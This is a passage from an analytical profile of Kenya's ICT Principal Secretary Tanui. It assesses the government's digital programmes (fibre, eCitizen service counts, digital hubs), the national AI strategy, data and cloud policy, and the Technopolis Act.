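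Tanui himself gave the fullest summary of results in November 2025, when he presented the spending plans of ten state departments, from roads to petroleum, for the three financial years from July 2026. He also reviewed the three years to June 2025, having taken office five months into that period.

| ICT programme | Result, July 2022 to June 2025 | Target, July 2026 to June 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone fibre laid | 7,152 km | 37,685 km |
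| Public institutions connected | 1,114, plus 82 hospitals | 18,500 |
| Public Wi-Fi hotspots | none given | 22,456 |
| Government services online | 17,668 | 100 per cent |
| Young people trained in digital skills | 1,556,561 | none given |

To meet the new targets, the department would have to lay fibre five times as fast as it has so far and connect institutions more than 15 times as fast, with less than half the money it says it needs. For 2026/27 it asked for Sh39.8 billion and its allocation was Sh18 billion, or 45 per cent. The ten departments together got 58 per cent of what they asked for.

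Tanui gave figures for what the ICT department built, but not for how much it spent building it. He gave past spending only for the ten departments combined, which used Sh1.06 trillion of an approved Sh1.24 trillion.

### How many government services are online?

President Ruto wanted 5,000 of 7,000 government services online by June 2023. At the end of July, Owalo announced that the ministry had "fully digitalised" 5,084 of 9,362, according to The Star's *We've fully digitised 5,084 government services* (2023).

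The official count of services on eCitizen, the government's online portal, then rose quickly. Owalo later put it at 17,000, according to Kenya News Agency's *Govt plans to digitise 80% of state services*. Ng'enoh (2025), in *State*, reported 22,510 services from 583 agencies by December 2025. Mzalendo's *Digitization and Automation of Government Services*, which tracks the government's promises, gives more than 23,000 for February 2026, up from 350 in 2022.

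Kabogo gave a Senate committee a very different account in mid-2026. He said that 12 per cent of some 6,000 services run by national and county bodies worked online from start to finish, 30 per cent mixed online and manual steps, and 58 per cent were still mainly manual. On average, users completed only 37 per cent of online transactions. Yet in the same session, Nyarangi reported, he said that eCitizen carried 22,000 services.

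Both figures can be true because they measure different things. A service counts as on eCitizen once an agency has added it to the portal, even if people can only apply or pay there and an official does the rest on paper. Kabogo's 12 per cent, about 720 services, covers only those with no manual step. Public bodies hold around 635 million paper records and have digitised less than a tenth of them, so someone often still has to find a paper file to process an online application.

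The two counts must also use different units, since 22,000 services cannot be a subset of 6,000. The portal probably lists each permit, fee or form separately, while the assessment grouped them. Kabogo's total also included the counties, which had put only about 450 services on eCitizen.

The ICT Authority's *Digital Readiness Assessment* found an average completion rate of 39 per cent across a sample of 102 services. The Controller of Budget, who oversees government spending, reported that agencies had added 1,695 services by 31 March 2026 against an annual target of 11,000. She called this "dismal", according to Eastleigh Voice's *Only 1,695 government services out of 11,000 migrated to eCitizen platform*.

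Different definitions do not fully explain the discrepancies. Owalo's 5,084 "fully" digital services in 2023 cannot have met the standard that only about 720 met three years later. Tanui's own numbers are also hard to reconcile. In March 2025 he spoke of more than 20,000 services, but his November presentation lists 17,668 added in the three years to June 2025, which makes about 18,000 with the original 350. Kabogo's figure is more useful to someone who needs a licence.

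eCitizen has been more successful at collecting money. Kabogo said average daily revenue had risen from Sh50 million to Sh600 million. But the High Court ruled that the portal's Sh50 charge per transaction was illegal, partly because the government had introduced it without consulting the public. The government responded with draft regulations that would tie the fee to the value of the transaction. It took ownership of the platform in 2023 but still pays three private firms to run it.

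### Fibre, Wi-Fi and digital hubs

Fibre has the clearest results. Kenya's network had reached 13,590 km by June 2025, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Optic Fibre Stories*. The government aimed for more than 100,000 km by 2027, with private companies laying part of it. At the department's recent pace of about 2,400 km a year, the state's contribution will be small.

Public Wi-Fi is harder to judge because Tanui's presentation sets a target for new hotspots without giving the number already installed. In February 2025, members of the National Assembly's ICT committee complained about hotspots that did not work. Tanui acknowledged that the department had trouble sustaining both the Wi-Fi and the digital hubs and said it was developing solutions, according to People Daily's *MPs corner CS Kabogo over stalled projects in ICT Ministry* (2025). That October, members were still asking how many hotspots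 worked, after Sh34.3 billion of spending on the project.

The digital hubs are local centres where young people can learn computer skills and find online work. The plan in Ndung'u's time was to set up 1,450 of them across the country's wards, according to the Government Advertising Agency. Each constituency would pay for the buildings from its development fund, and the ministry would equip them.

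This division of work caused much of the trouble. *Empty digital hubs raise concern as youth wait for access* (Wanjiku, 2026) reported that by 3 April 2026 the programme had shrunk to 391 planned hubs, of which 271 were running. Another 101 were finished but idle. "We have built buildings, but we have not put the pews," Kabogo told Parliament, and called the situation a national embarrassment.

He blamed late deliveries of computers, constituency offices that had not bought furniture, slow electricity connections and the procurement rules for the World Bank-supported parts of the programme. He promised each idle hub 50 devices by the end of May and electricity by June. Members were sceptical because he had already promised working hubs by December 2025. The ICT Authority's chief executive, Stanley Kamanguya, had also admitted at a budget review that the hubs were behind schedule, according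 to KBC's *MPs demand accountability in ICT projects as budget review reveals gaps*.

The department does not control the constituency funds or the power company, but equipping the hubs was the ministry's job, and Tanui knew of the problem more than a year before Kabogo's apology.

The training figures look better. The department trained over 1.5 million young people in three years through the Presidential Digital Talent Programme and Ajira, a programme for online work. Over the same period it linked 182,568 young people to online job opportunities, about 12 for every 100 it trained. Tanui did not say how many of them found paid work.

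### The AI strategy

Kenya launched its first national AI strategy, the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (Government of Kenya, 2025), in Nairobi in late March 2025. Tanui signed the acknowledgements but was not its sole or main author. His ministry led the work, and specialists at three workshops elected a smaller working group to guide the drafting. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, led the interviews, focus groups and town hall meetings. Germany, the European Union, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry supported the project.

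Most of the text was probably written before Kabogo arrived. Kabogo signed the foreword, but Tanui's acknowledgements thank the Cabinet Secretary for "her support", which must refer to Ndung'u.

The strategy covers infrastructure, data and research, with governance as one of several supporting themes. On infrastructure, it calls for wider broadband and, within five years, three data centres capable of running AI and a factory making AI chips in Kenya. The chip factory is the least realistic item, because such plants cost billions of dollars and the department's whole development allocation for 2026/27 is Sh14.4 billion.

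On data, the government would write a national policy, set common standards and create a legal framework for sharing data between public bodies and companies. It would also tighten the rules on keeping Kenyan data in the country. The reasoning is that Kenya's heavy reliance on foreign data centres weakens its control over information about its citizens.

The governance plan starts with a national AI policy and a "soft" regulatory framework, which usually means guidance and voluntary standards. Companies could test products under supervision in regulatory sandboxes. The plan also includes safety standards, compliance audits, and a national institute for AI risk and safety. An AI Act would come later, "as AI matures in Kenya".

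The strategy therefore has no binding force of its own. Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030* describes it as a statement of policy ambitions, and according to the strategy itself, Kenya had no law specifically regulating AI. Companies using personal information would still be subject to the Data Protection Act.

Funding is another weakness. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* gives the cost over five years, or about Sh30 billion a year. That is twice the department's development allocation for all its work, so most of the money would have to come from investors, donors or other parts of government.

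### Tanui's statements on AI and data

Tanui mostly talks about AI as an economic opportunity. Vidija (2025) reported in *Government to unveil AI draft policy in two months, says PS Tanui* that at an industry event in Barcelona on 3 March 2025, he said AI could be "a game-changer in our digital economy" and mentioned its use in health, mining and manufacturing. According to the law firm Michalsons, he later said of the strategy that Kenya should be a "pacesetter" in AI, particularly in Africa. In the ministry's account of the launch, he pointed to innovation hubs and a new training centre for public servants, set up with the United Nations Development Programme.

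His clearest remarks on AI risk also come from Barcelona. "The absence of clear guidelines has hindered our ability to govern AI effectively," he said, warning that this left room for misuse. He wanted international security measures to keep AI in safe hands and tools to detect unethical uses. He also mentioned cybersecurity and data protection.

These concerns are about what people might do with AI. Tanui has said little in public about the risks of advanced AI itself, such as systems that act against their developers' intentions.

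He has been slower to deliver rules than to ask for them. The Barcelona report mentions an AI "draft policy" ready for release, but the document released later that month was the strategy. On 29 May 2026 he told data centre operators that the government was still developing its AI policies and finalising its data policies, according to Owiti (2026), in *Kenya targets digital economy growth by 2035*.

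At that meeting he argued that AI needs standardised data, and that government and business should build a "value chain" for data like those in other industries. In a speech that January he had presented data privacy as a source of trust. The two aims are compatible only if the new framework limits what companies may do with the data they receive.

Tanui also said the government wanted to expand the digital economy from $7 billion to $100 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 34 per cent a year. He thought more data centres and cloud services could help, and cited India and Malaysia as examples. Kenya then had close to 20 data centres, and the American software company Oracle had confirmed plans for a cloud region, a group of data centres from which it would rent out computing power. An Oracle site in Kenya would keep data inside the country, in line with the AI strategy, but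 under a foreign company's management.

### Cloud policy and the Technopolis Act

The government also adopted a cloud policy in 2025, and in July 2026 the ministry appears to have published guidelines for carrying it out. Tanui's part in the policy is unclear, although his department organised the May meeting with cloud providers.

The Technopolis Act matters more directly to his career because it gave the Konza authority the statute it had been seeking when he ran it. The government introduced the bill in April 2024, the National Assembly passed it that November, the Senate amended it a year later, and the Assembly accepted the amendments on 14 April 2026, according to People Daily's *Ruto signs 3 bills into law*. Ruto signed the bill on 11 May.

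The Act replaces the 2012 order that created KoTDA (Sama, *President Ruto Signs Technopolis Act Opening Door for New Tech Cities*, 2026). KoTDA became the Technopolis Development Authority, which can plan and manage technology cities anywhere in Kenya. In those cities, it allocates land to investors, approves developments, and issues construction permits and operating licences (Owili, *Kenya creates technopolis authority to develop Konza-like cities*). A new tribunal hears appeals against licensing and development decisions (State House Kenya, *President Ruto Assents to Income Tax, SEZ and Technopolis Bills*).

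Little changed immediately for investors already at Konza. Adhiambo (2026) reported in *Konza Technopolis renamed Technopolis Development Authority* that the authority told them its contracts, assets and debts were unaffected and its offices would stay on the site. Over time, investors should have fewer offices to deal with, since one body can now handle both the land and the permits. The risk is that the authority, which struggled to fill its posts and finish one city, will spread itself over several.

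Tanui had an interest in the law as Konza's former chief executive and the head of the department that oversees Konza, but the published accounts of the law's passage credit Parliament and the President and do not describe any part he played.

### The Digital Transformation Center

Around early December 2026, Kenya launched the second phase of the Digital Transformation Center, a joint programme with the European Union, Germany, France and Estonia. This phase will last until 2029. The German development agency GIZ ran the centre earlier, when it helped to pay for the AI strategy. The new phase combines AI governance, digital jobs and public digital systems, according to *Kenya's Digital Transformation Center Enters Phase II With Delivery as the Test* (Ngugi, 2026).

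Ngugi points out that Kenya now has plenty of frameworks, including the AI strategy, the cloud policy, the Technopolis Act and a new National Cybersecurity Agency. The agency was among the targets Tanui presented in November 2025, so the department has met at least one target early. But he argues that the frameworks do not yet show whether anyone gets a licence faster or finds a remote job, a gap the second phase is supposed to close. Ngugi's account does not give Tanui a specific role in the programme.

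### Tanui's post in late 2026

Tanui is still Principal Secretary for ICT and Digital Economy. The most recent official confirmation is the October 2026 press release from the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. One news story from June 2026 calls him the "Public Service" Principal Secretary, apparently by mistake. That same month, he received the new Principal Secretary for Basic Education, John Ololtuaa, to discuss digital learning. *PS Tanui, Ololtuaa discuss digital learning in schools* (Kibugi, 2026) gives his usual title.

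The ICT ministry's *Ministry Leadership* lists him as a Chief of the Order of the Burning Spear (CBS), a higher rank than he held when Ruto nominated him. It also shows how the department's work has changed. By 2026 the department had four directorates, including ones for the digital economy and emerging technologies and for digital and data governance. None of its three senior officials had those subjects in their titles in 2022.
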